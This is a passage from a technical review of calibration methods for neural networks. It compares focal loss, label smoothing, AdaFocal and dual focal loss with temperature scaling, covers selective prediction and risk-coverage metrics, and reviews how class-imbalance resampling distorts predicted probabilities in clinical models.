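| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 5.1% | 1.1 | 2.0% | 22.8% |
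| FLSD-53 | 4.5% | 1.1 | 2.0% | 23.2% |

Without temperature scaling, focal loss gives a calibration error more than 12 percentage points lower than cross-entropy does, far more than chance could explain. With temperature scaling, the difference is less than 1.5 points. The table has only one network for each loss, and Mukhoti and colleagues' confidence intervals come only from resampling the test images, so they don't account for variation between training runs. The smaller difference is therefore much weaker evidence that focal loss improves calibration.

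MMCE barely changed the ECE before scaling, although it is the only one of these methods that targets calibration directly. Carrell and colleagues found that networks trained with cross-entropy are already almost perfectly calibrated on their training images, so a penalty computed on those images probably has little to correct.

Focal loss also got more tuning than the losses it was compared with. Mukhoti and colleagues tried three fixed values of γ and at least four schedules, but only two values of α for label smoothing. They searched temperatures in steps of 0.1 and chose the one with the lowest ECE on held-out data, whereas Guo and colleagues had minimised cross-entropy. They meant this choice to favour the baselines, and report that it did make them stronger.

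Results for the same loss vary a lot between laboratories. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and temperature scaling, Guo and colleagues report an ECE of 1.3%, and Mukhoti and colleagues report 4.4%. Focal loss with γ = 3 reached 4.0% in the same experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues, so the gap between laboratories is several times as large as the difference between the two losses. The laboratories trained their networks and fitted the temperature differently, and either difference could account for the gap.

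### The text task where focal loss did worse

On SST Binary, the film-review task, focal loss with γ = 3 overcorrected and made the network underconfident. Results for other values of γ show that the outcome depends strongly on this setting.

| γ | ECE before scaling | Fitted T | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 7.4% | 1.8 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 1.6 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
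| 3 | 16.1% | 0.5 | 1.8% |

Going from γ = 2 to γ = 3 turned the best calibrated network into the worst. After temperature scaling, the order reversed again, but these last figures say little. The test set has only 1,821 sentences, so chance alone could produce an average ECE of up to about 1.8% here. (With two classes, confidence is always at least 0.5, so the predictions occupy only eight of the 15 bins.)

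A developer could use held-out data to find the right γ, but would have to retrain the network for each value tried, whereas fitting a temperature to a trained network takes a fraction of a second.

Focal loss also lowered accuracy on the other text task, sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The error rate was 29.3% with γ = 3 and 26.7% with cross-entropy. On the image tasks, the error rates of the two losses differed by at most about 1.3 percentage points.

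### Whether the gain survives temperature scaling

Wang and colleagues (2021) objected to training with losses that restrain confidence. According to Tao, Dong and Xu (2023), the objection is that these losses push predictions towards similar values, so the network no longer distinguishes easy inputs from hard ones. Temperature scaling can spread the predictions out afterwards, but it can't restore that distinction. An overconfident network may therefore be a better starting point for temperature scaling.

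For example, suppose a network is right on 82% of hard images and 98% of easy ones, with equal numbers of each. If it is overconfident and gives them logits of 3 and 8, a temperature of 2 makes both confidences correct. A second network with the same accuracy gives every image a logit of 2.5, so temperature scaling can only give them all the same confidence, which is 0.90 at the best temperature. After scaling, both networks have an ECE of zero, but the first has a cross-entropy of 0.28 and the second 0.33.

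A fair test of the objection therefore requires a proper score after scaling as well as ECE. Mukhoti and colleagues report both in their appendix. The table shows the number of their eleven combinations in which each loss did better than cross-entropy.

| Loss | Lower ECE before scaling | Lower ECE after scaling | Lower cross-entropy after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 10 | 0 | 1 |
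| Brier score | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| FLSD-53 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The objection holds for label smoothing. Its calibration error was lower than that of cross-entropy in ten of eleven cases before temperature scaling, but higher in all eleven afterward. The largest reversal was for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, where scaling reduced the error from 21.0% to 4.3% with cross-entropy but only from 12.9% to 7.5% with label smoothing.

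The objection doesn't hold for focal loss on these images. After temperature scaling, both versions of focal loss had lower cross-entropy than ordinary training in all nine image combinations, and higher cross-entropy only on the two text tasks. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, cross-entropy was 0.87 with γ = 3, compared with 1.07 for ordinary training and 1.20 for label smoothing. These temperatures minimised ECE, so other temperatures might lower the figures somewhat. The eleven combinations share datasets and architectures, so they aren't independent trials, but the contrast between label smoothing and focal loss is hard to dismiss.

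Müller and colleagues had already seen label smoothing remove information in experiments with distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without label smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. With label smoothing, the teacher's error rate fell to 0.59%, but the student's rose to 0.91%. Label smoothing had made the teacher's outputs similar for all examples of a class, so the student could no longer learn from them which digits resembled each other.

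Wang and colleagues proposed inverse focal loss, which, unlike focal loss, gives more weight to examples that the network already predicts well. Tao and colleagues trained networks with it on ten of the same combinations. After temperature scaling, it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in six cases, but than FLSD-53 in only two. Tao and colleagues note that these results are worse than those Wang and colleagues reported, but they used a single random seed, so their results are not conclusive.

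The choice of post-hoc method may matter too. Vasilev and D'yakonov applied several methods to DenseNet-121 networks trained on CIFAR-100. With temperature scaling, the calibration error was nearly the same for cross-entropy (0.258) and for focal loss with γ = 3 (0.252). With histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the frequency observed in its bin, the error was 0.210 for cross-entropy and rose steadily with γ, to 0.283 at γ = 3. Two other architectures showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues would predict this, but a more mundane explanation is that focal loss spreads the predictions over more bins, so each bin has fewer examples and its observed frequency is less reliable.

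### ImageNet reverses the ranking

The case for focal loss looks quite different on ImageNet. In *AdaFocal*, Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022) trained three kinds of network on ImageNet and measured ECE with 15 equal-mass bins. Each cell gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | FLSD-53 | AdaFocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.9% → 1.5% | 10.1% → 4.5% | 16.8% → 2.6% | 1.9% → 1.9% |
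| ResNet-110 | 1.3% → 1.3% | 4.0% → 2.8% | 18.7% → 2.5% | 1.2% → 1.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.8% → 1.8% | 5.3% → 1.4% | 19.2% → 2.2% | 1.5% → 1.5% |

Training with FLSD-53 gave far worse calibration than training with cross-entropy, and label smoothing was also worse. After temperature scaling, all three networks were still worse calibrated with FLSD-53 than with cross-entropy.

The reason is that the networks trained with cross-entropy were not overconfident. Their fitted temperatures were 0.88, 1.00 and 1.00, which means they were close to calibrated or slightly underconfident. Training with focal loss added underconfidence and gave fitted temperatures between 0.70 and 0.74. Komisarenko and Kull's account of focal loss, in which its underconfidence offsets the overconfidence caused by overfitting, predicts this result.

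It also explains why Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing helped on ImageNet. Their Inception-v4 network needed a temperature of 1.4, so it was overconfident and its calibration could improve. Even on the same dataset, the effect of a loss depends on how well calibrated the network would have been with ordinary training. A developer can check this with only one training run, by using cross-entropy and then fitting a temperature. If the temperature is close to 1, calibration is not a reason to use a loss that lowers confidence.

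### Adjusting γ during training

AdaFocal, the method in the last column of the table, tries to find the right amount of correction automatically. After every epoch, it sorts held-out examples into 15 bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. It then updates the γ of each bin by

new γ = old γ × exp(confidence − accuracy).

Each training example uses the γ of the bin that contains q, its predicted probability for the correct class. If confidence in a bin is 0.05 above accuracy, γ grows by about 5% per epoch and doubles in 14 epochs. If confidence is below accuracy, γ shrinks. Once γ falls below 0.2, the method switches that bin to inverse focal loss, −(1 + q)^|γ| ln q, which pushes confidence up.

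No single γ suits every case. On CIFAR-10, the fitted γ settled near 1 for the most confident predictions and near 20, the highest value allowed, for the least confident. On ImageNet, every bin except the top one switched to inverse focal loss at some point.

Before temperature scaling, AdaFocal had the lowest ECE of six methods in 14 of 15 combinations of network and dataset. It also had a lower ECE than temperature-scaled cross-entropy, a stronger baseline, in 14 of 15. The advantage was clearest on CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.4% with AdaFocal and 3.7% with scaled cross-entropy. On ImageNet, the differences were at most 0.4 percentage points in either direction.

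This is better evidence than most, since Ghosh and colleagues report averages over five runs and checked the results with debiased estimators. Their baselines need more caution, because their error rates for all five rival methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and one newsgroup task match those of Mukhoti and colleagues to the second decimal. Five new runs would not reproduce so many figures exactly, so at least the error rates must come from the earlier networks.

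AdaFocal needs held-out data, as temperature scaling does. Temperature scaling uses it once, to fit one number, while AdaFocal uses it after every epoch to adjust 15 values of γ. Some of AdaFocal's advantage may come from this extra flexibility rather than from focal loss itself.

### Looking at the strongest rival class

Ordinary focal loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. Tao and colleagues argue that this misses something. If the correct class has a probability of 0.5, the rest may be spread thinly over many classes or concentrated on one close rival, and focal loss treats both cases alike. Their dual focal loss is

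−(1 − q + r)^γ ln q,

where q is the probability of the correct class and r is the highest probability among the classes ranked below it. With γ = 3 and 100 classes, the loss at q = 0.5 is 0.67 if a rival has 0.49, but 0.09 if the other 99 classes share the rest equally. Ordinary focal loss is 0.09 in both cases. The network therefore keeps learning from examples with a close rival, which counteracts the underconfidence that focal loss would otherwise cause.

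A ResNet-50 trained with dual focal loss had an ECE of 1.1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on CIFAR-10. The fitted temperature was 1.0 for all ten networks that Tao and colleagues trained with this loss, so temperature scaling did not change their probabilities. Dual focal loss gave a lower ECE than temperature-scaled FLSD-53 in eight of the ten cases and than temperature-scaled cross-entropy in all ten.

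However, each result comes from a single seed, and some baselines are networks that Mukhoti and colleagues trained and released. A perfectly calibrated network could also get an ECE of 0.5% on CIFAR-10 by chance, so differences smaller than that between the best methods mean little. Tao and colleagues found dual focal loss and AdaFocal evenly matched, and combining them usually gave slightly lower figures than either alone. Their main experiments leave out full ImageNet, where ordinary focal loss did worst and a fix for underconfidence would matter most.

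The AdaFocal and dual focal loss studies both rely on baselines from Mukhoti and colleagues, so the three studies are not independent confirmations that focal loss beats cross-entropy on CIFAR. If those cross-entropy networks were unusually hard to calibrate, all three comparisons would be affected. This is a real possibility, because Guo and colleagues obtained low ECE with scaled cross-entropy.

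Margin-based label smoothing modifies ordinary label smoothing by penalising the gap between the largest logit and each of the others only when that gap exceeds a chosen margin. With two classes and a margin of 4, it would not affect predictions with confidence up to 0.982. This avoids pulling every prediction towards the same target, which seems to be why ordinary label smoothing loses information. *ACLS* (2023) argues that the penalty is unlikely to restrain the correct class itself, so the network can stay overconfident, and proposes an adaptive form of smoothing instead.

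### Work since 2025

Networks have changed since most of these experiments. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that modern networks are often better calibrated without any treatment than the older ones that prompted this research. Citing Wang and colleagues, it adds that overconfidence isn't always the main failure. Losses that lower confidence were a response to networks with fitted temperatures of 2 or more. For networks with temperatures near 1, the ImageNet results are the better guide.

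Noisy labels can also remove the overconfidence, as they did in Sarkar's experiment with digit images, and a loss that lowers confidence further would then be the wrong choice.

*h-calibration* (2025) raises two general objections to changing the training: methods that work by reducing overfitting or penalising confident outputs have no guaranteed connection to calibration error, and they require retraining. The focal loss results fit the first objection well, since the same setting lowered the ECE by 12 points on CIFAR-100 and raised it by 14 on ImageNet.

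Supporters of training-time methods reply that temperature scaling relies on later inputs resembling the held-out ones, and according to the 2026 survey, it doesn't by itself make a network robust to unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the spread of the predicted probabilities separates CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. For a ResNet-110, the AUC was 0.62 with cross-entropy and 0.97 with focal loss (γ = 3), and temperature scaling changed neither by much. For a Wide ResNet, however, the figures were 0.97 and 0.98. With only one network per loss, it is impossible to tell whether focal loss improved the ResNet-110 result or whether that particular cross-entropy network happened to be unusually poor. The test measures only ranking, so a high AUC doesn't mean that the probabilities were right.

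*Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) adds an argument from transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a network trained by someone else to a new task. The developer may have no data for calibrating the original network, and fitting a temperature afterwards does not change its weights. If calibrated starting weights are useful, they have to come from the original training.

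Their loss gives the network one additional class, "unknown". For each example, it is

−(1 − q)^γ × [t ln q + β(1 − t) ln u],

where q is the probability of the correct class and u that of "unknown". The target t starts at 1 and then follows a running average of the network's own predictions for the correct class. The factor β is the amount by which the most likely wrong class exceeds "unknown", or zero if it doesn't.

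If the network gives 0.6 to the correct class, 0.3 to a wrong one and 0.05 to "unknown", and t is 0.96, then β is 0.25 and the "unknown" term makes up only about 6% of the loss. That share is larger for an example that the network keeps getting wrong. If the network gives the correct class 0.1 in every epoch, and each new target is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the prediction, t falls to about 0.5 after eight epochs. With 0.8 on a wrong class and 0.05 on "unknown", β is 0.75 and the "unknown" term makes up about half of the loss. Training therefore moves probability from the wrong class to "unknown" for examples that the network can't fit.

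Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report that, on four benchmark datasets, Socrates loss trained more stably and offered a better trade-off between accuracy and calibration than existing methods. They measure calibration throughout training, not only at the end, which reduces the risk of reporting a final epoch where calibration happened to be good. Their theoretical case closely resembles the one for focal loss, relying on smaller gradients once the network is confident and on a bound involving the divergence between predictions and targets. For both losses, the argument from gradients is more convincing than the one from the bound.

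Both of the method's settings, γ and the rate at which t follows the predictions, need tuning for each dataset and architecture. Tuning was also the source of focal loss's problems on SST Binary and ImageNet. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues call a network acceptably calibrated for less critical tasks when its ECE is below 10%. By that standard, every cross-entropy network that Mukhoti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 would pass without any correction, as would all three ImageNet networks that focal loss made worse.

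## Experiments on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Most of the experiments above evaluate losses by expected calibration error (ECE). But when a network answers some cases and passes the rest to a person, its wrong answers also need to have lower confidence than its right ones. A loss can improve ECE while making this separation worse.

### The risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, a network answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases on. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate on those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

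Suppose two networks each classify ten messages and get two wrong. If we rank each network's predictions from most to least confident, network A's errors are 7th and 10th, and network B's are 2nd and 9th.

| Messages answered | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 6 | 0% | 17% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |

A platform that could not accept any errors could let A answer six messages but B only one. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all coverages, so lower is better. It is 0.058 for A and 0.214 for B. A perfect ranking would still have an AURC of 0.031 here, because the two errors count once the network answers every message. Some researchers subtract this minimum to get the excess AURC, which depends less on accuracy. Others report an AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer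 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.875 for A and 0.5 for B, so B's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

A calibrated network's confidence can still be useless for deciding which predictions to accept. If the network is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9, its ECE is zero, but any threshold accepts either every case or none. Picking cases at random would leave the error rate at 10% at every coverage.

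Confidences can also rank answers well while being badly calibrated. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, point out that raising perfect confidences to the 1,000th power would leave their order, and so the risk-coverage curve, unchanged. But the values would be absurd, since 0.999 would become 0.37 and 0.99 would become 0.00004.

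### Why recalibration rarely improves the ranking

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that if an adjustment preserves the order of the confidences, the network answers exactly the same cases at each coverage level. According to *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), recalibration can't restore information about the input that the score has lost.

With two classes, temperature scaling preserves the order of inputs ranked by confidence. With more classes, it can change the order, because its effect on confidence depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose one input has a confidence of 0.60 and one other class at 0.40, while a second input has a confidence of 0.55 and 45 other classes at 0.01 each. A temperature of 0.5 reverses their order by raising the first confidence to 0.69 and the second to 0.99. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective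 Classifier?* (2025), such reordering can improve the ranking slightly, while histogram binning tends to make it worse.

### Label smoothing and focal loss on small images

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether methods that improve calibration also help detect errors. They trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs per setting. The table gives the average AURC in thousandths for seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset.

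| Dataset | Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 9.9 | 24.5 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 6.2 | 19.4 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvMixer | 8.3 | 18.5 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 93.9 | 111.2 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 52.0 | 58.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 67.4 | 76.2 | 73.4 |

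Label smoothing more than doubled the AURC on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 9–18% on CIFAR-100. Focal loss also raised the AURC every time, but usually by much less. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the increase with focal loss was smaller than the variation between runs, and about half of the increase came from lower accuracy rather than worse ranking. This network's AUC was 0.908 with cross-entropy, 0.907 with focal loss and 0.819 with label smoothing. Focal loss also cut its ECE from 4.1% to 1.6%, so here it improved calibration while barely affecting the ranking.

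Zhu and colleagues also tried temperature scaling. A temperature fitted on held-out images made error detection slightly worse, and even the best temperature for the test images improved it only negligibly.

The paper concludes that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting errors, but its results are more mixed. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, lowered the AURC (lower is better) for three of the four networks on CIFAR-100 but raised it for all four on CIFAR-10.

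They attribute this to the methods lowering the confidence of right answers as well as wrong ones, which makes the two groups overlap more. As evidence, they show that mixup and label smoothing increase the ECE computed on right answers alone. This is weak evidence compared with the drop in AUC, because even a perfectly calibrated network has a nonzero ECE on right answers, since some of them must have a confidence below 1.

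Calibration can improve without making the ranking worse. Zhu and colleagues kept cross-entropy but looked for weights at which the loss stays low even after small changes to them, and averaged the weights from several points in training. Together, these changes to the training procedure lowered the ResNet-110's AURC on CIFAR-10 from 9.9 to 5.6 thousandths and its ECE from 4.1% to 0.5%. The table shows no similar benefit for focal loss, though Kimura and Naganuma's argument that focal loss reduces curvature might suggest one.

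*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, reports that many methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs make it harder to detect errors on familiar ones.

### Label smoothing on larger tasks

Xia and colleagues tested label smoothing on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-S-16), and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. They changed only the amount of smoothing, α, between training runs and left out methods such as mixup that also alter the labels.

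On both tasks, label smoothing made selective prediction worse, and stronger smoothing made it worse still. The smoothed networks were slightly more accurate than the cross-entropy networks when they answered nearly everything, but became less accurate than them as coverage fell. With errors limited to 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could classify almost no images. In one street scene, both kinds of network misclassified part of a pavement as road, but only for the smoothed network was this error among its most confident predictions. Measuring uncertainty by entropy instead of confidence gave similar results.

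To test networks on images they fit less well, Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes. The table shows how many errors each network made on the 10% of images (about 9,100) where it was most confident.

| Smoothing α | ResNet-50 | ViT-S-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 168 (1.8%) | 125 (1.4%) |
| 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 260 (2.9%) |
| 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 357 (3.9%) |
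| 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 548 (6.0%) |

Sketches account for much, but not all, of the increase. With α = 0.1, the ResNet-50 accepted fewer photographs than with cross-entropy (7,422 against 7,940) but misclassified more of them (174 against 94).

Smaller experiments on film reviews, two tabular datasets, and CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet found an effect in the same direction. The effect was weaker on the tabular data, even with α = 0.6. The networks trained on that data made few errors, so their risk-coverage curves are imprecise.

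### Why label smoothing damages the ranking

Xia and colleagues look for the cause in the gradients. Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing adds

α(η_k − 1/K)

to the slope of the expected loss with respect to the logit of class k, where η_k is the true probability of that class and K is the number of classes. A positive term pushes the logit down. For the class that the network predicts, η_k is the probability that the prediction is right. Label smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down more strongly when the prediction is more likely to be right, whatever the network's current confidence.

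Suppose a network with 1,000 classes has a confidence of 0.9 on each of two images, but its prediction has a 0.95 chance of being right for the first and only a 0.3 chance for the second. With α = 0.1, the extra slope from smoothing is 0.095 for the first image and 0.030 for the second. Smoothing therefore pushes down the top logit about three times as hard for the first image, so the second tends to end up with the higher confidence even though its prediction is less likely to be right.

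The same happens when each image has a single label. If the prediction matches the label, smoothing pushes the top logit down. If it doesn't, smoothing barely changes the top logit but pushes down the logit of the labelled class, which makes the network more confident in its mistake than it would be with cross-entropy.

These gradients come from training images, but selective prediction is used on new ones, so Xia and colleagues looked for the same pattern in test images. Among predictions with equal confidence, networks trained with label smoothing had higher top logits on wrong answers than on right ones, while networks trained with cross-entropy had about the same top logits on both.

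The ideal minimiser of label smoothing preserves the order of the confidences, so the damage occurs only in a network that has misjudged some inputs, as any network trained on limited data does. An ideally trained network would not treat the two images alike. It would give their predicted classes probabilities of 0.855 and 0.270, in the same order as without smoothing, although smoothing takes more off the larger one.

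The larger effect on sketches and the smaller one on simple tabular data fit this explanation, but this evidence is indirect because the tasks differ in many other ways. Training the same network on increasing amounts of the same data would test the explanation more directly.

### Recovering the ranking after training

Since the top logit of a smoothed network contains information that its confidence lacks, a developer can use it to improve the ranking without retraining. Xia and colleagues do this with logit normalisation, a method from Cattelan and Silva. It subtracts the average logit m from each logit z_k and replaces the confidence with

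score = max_k (z_k − m) / (Σ_k |z_k − m|^p)^(1/p).

The developer chooses the power p, here from 1 to 8, that gives the lowest AURC on held-out data.

For two inputs with the same confidence, this score is usually lower for the one with the higher top logit. Suppose a network with ten classes gives one input top logits of 10 and 8, gives another 15 and 13, and sets the rest to zero. Both inputs have a confidence of 0.88, but with p = 5 their scores are 0.956 and 0.933. In a smoothed network, the prediction for the second input is more likely to be wrong, so lowering its score improves the ranking.

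On ImageNet and Cityscapes, logit normalisation brought the risk-coverage curves of the smoothed networks close to those of the cross-entropy networks, and the smoothed networks kept their slightly better accuracy at full coverage. It made little difference to the cross-entropy networks, as expected if their top logits contain no extra information about errors. In one street scene, a large misclassified area still ranked among the most confident predictions after normalisation. The normalised score is not a probability, so a developer has to choose the threshold from held-out error rates or calibrate the score separately.

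A negative α would in theory reverse the effect during training, but it would put some targets outside the range from 0 to 1. The loss then has no minimum, and Xia and colleagues could not get training to run stably.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work adds some evidence on label smoothing but little on focal loss. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) examines how well a network's uncertainty ranks ambiguous items. The correlation was 0.487 without smoothing and between 0.446 and 0.489 with various amounts of it. Smoothing brought no real improvement, which makes sense because it softens the target by the same amount for clear and ambiguous items. It also did much less damage than in Xia and colleagues' experiments, but both results can hold because an ambiguous item is not necessarily one the network gets wrong.

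Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) use focal loss as a baseline in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*. Their own method estimates which predictions are probably wrong and flattens the probabilities for those. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it left fewer confident mistakes than focal loss, with a competitive ECE. This shows that focal loss can be improved on, but not whether it ranks errors better or worse than cross-entropy. More direct evidence on that comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found a small but consistent disadvantage for focal loss.

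Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, measured both ECE and AURC on 917 images of cervical cells. They compared a single network with the average of two networks, after temperature scaling. All the networks used label smoothing with α = 0.1, so the study can't isolate the effect of the loss, but it shows that ECE and AURC can disagree.

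| Measure | Single network | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Abnormal images missed | 10 | 14 |

The average of two networks was worse calibrated, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in all five cross-validation folds. The large difference in error-free coverage deserves less weight, because each figure depends on a single confident mistake.

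### What each measure misses

The ECE compares average confidence with accuracy within each bin, so it doesn't show whether the network could have told the right answers in a bin from the wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated network gets one in ten of its answers wrong at a confidence of 0.9.

The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't show whether predictions with a confidence of 0.98 are wrong 2% of the time. Calibrated confidence would also let a platform estimate its error rate on the accepted cases without labels, as one minus their average confidence.

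AURC has two other limitations. It averages over every coverage, including those a platform would never use, so when two networks' curves cross, the one with the better AURC can be worse at the coverages the platform does use. AURC also counts all errors equally. In the Pap smear study, the average of two networks had a clearly better AURC but missed more abnormal images.

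## Studies of class weighting and resampling on imbalanced data

With unlimited data, weighting a rare class by w multiplies its predicted odds by w, and resampling to the equivalent class proportions does the same. Studies on real data show how closely trained models follow this rule, and whether weighting or resampling improves discrimination despite distorting the probabilities. Most of these studies use logistic regression or ensembles of decision trees. The evidence on neural networks comes from two networks in a clinical comparison and several image classifiers.

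Class weighting and resampling should distort probabilities in the same direction across different kinds of models, because the direction follows from the loss and not from the model. The size of the distortion may vary, since it depends on how closely a model fits its training data, and large neural networks can fit theirs perfectly.

### Logistic regression on ovarian tumours

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) examined how resampling affects logistic regression, using records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. The models predicted malignancy from the woman's age, the tumour's largest diameter and the number of papillary structures (small growths projecting into the tumour).

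The researchers trained the models on 2,695 of the women, either with the original class proportions or after making the two classes equal in size. They balanced the classes by random undersampling, random oversampling (which copies randomly chosen malignant cases) or SMOTE (which creates artificial malignant cases).

Resampling did not improve discrimination. The AUC on the other 674 women was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without it. But the calibration intercept, which is negative when predictions are too high, fell from about 0.05 without resampling to between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. At an intercept of −1.5, a woman with a predicted probability of 0.5 has about a 0.18 chance of a malignant tumour.

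The rule predicts this shift well. The training data had 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours, so balancing the classes should multiply the predicted odds of malignancy by 4.2 and give an intercept of −ln 4.2, or −1.44.

In this study, lowering the classification threshold had much the same effect on classification as resampling, but left the predicted probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually resample because a model trained on the original data seems to miss the rare class. With a threshold of 0.5, such a model found only about 30% of the malignant tumours. With either resampling or a threshold of 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, the models found 69–75% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 74–78% of the benign ones.

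Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then ran a simulation with 24 combinations of training set size (2,500 or 5,000), number of predictors (3 to 24) and base rate (30%, 10% or 1%). They set the predictors' strength so that the true model had an AUC of about 0.75. For each combination they drew 2,000 training sets and tested the resulting models on 100,000 new cases. The table compares the intercepts after resampling with those that the rule predicts.

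| Base rate | Intercept predicted by the rule | Median intercept after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Without resampling, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. No resampling method gave a higher median AUC than the original data. Undersampling often gave a lower one, especially with a low base rate, a small training set and many predictors. In the most extreme combination, undersampling left about 25 cases with the event and 25 without it to fit a model with 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression often failed to find a solution.

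Refitting only the intercept on the original training data almost always removed the overestimation, but it could not correct the calibration slope. The slope was below 1 after SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, after random oversampling, which means the predictions were also too extreme.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also point to a mistake in an earlier study, which claimed that undersampling improved the predicted probabilities for the rare class because the Brier score on positive cases fell. Raising every prediction lowers that score, so the drop does not show that the probabilities improved.

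### Ten clinical datasets and several kinds of model

The ovarian study left open whether more flexible models behave the same way. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation by Carriero and colleagues (2025) that covered several machine-learning methods. According to its summary, models trained without correction for class imbalance were always at least as well calibrated as the resampled ones, which overestimated risk. Standard recalibration did not fully correct their miscalibration.

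Andersen and colleagues studied the same question on ten clinical datasets. They retrained published prediction models and newly developed ones, changing only the class proportions in the training data. The outcomes included undiagnosed diabetes, low blood sugar and death in intensive care, and base rates ranged from 1.9% to 34.9%. Most of the models were logistic regressions or tree ensembles, and two were neural networks.

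Resampling changed the AUC very little. The median change was −0.002 with random oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The median Brier score worsened, rising by 0.029 to 0.080. Undersampling clearly raised the AUC in only one case, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar. Its AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

The next table gives the calibration intercepts for six of the models. They seem to come from a fit in which the slope could also vary, so each intercept describes the cases with a predicted probability of 0.5. XGBoost uses gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. AutoGluon automatically trains and combines several models. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained for tabular data.

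| Outcome and model | Base rate | Predicted by the rule | Original data | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Elevated ketones in type 1 diabetes, TabPFN | 21.6% | −1.29 | 0.07 | 0.61 | −1.31 | 0.02 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
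| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | 0.20 | −1.36 | −3.51 | −2.04 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

The neural network in the first row was trained on a telephone survey of 253,680 American adults. It followed the rule almost as closely as logistic regression did. After undersampling, people with a predicted probability of 0.5 had diabetes about 14% of the time. Resampling raised the network's Brier score from 0.098 to between 0.160 and 0.183, which is worse than the 0.120 obtained by predicting the base rate for everyone. The AUC fell only from 0.83 to between 0.80 and 0.82.

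This network probably could not memorise its training set, because the set had very many people for each input feature, so its results provide little evidence about networks that can.

TabPFN followed the rule only after undersampling. Its intercept was close to zero after SMOTE and positive after random oversampling, which means that after random oversampling, cases with a predicted probability of 0.5 had an actual risk above 0.5. The ketone dataset has only 1,768 measurements, so these intercepts are less precise than those from the survey.

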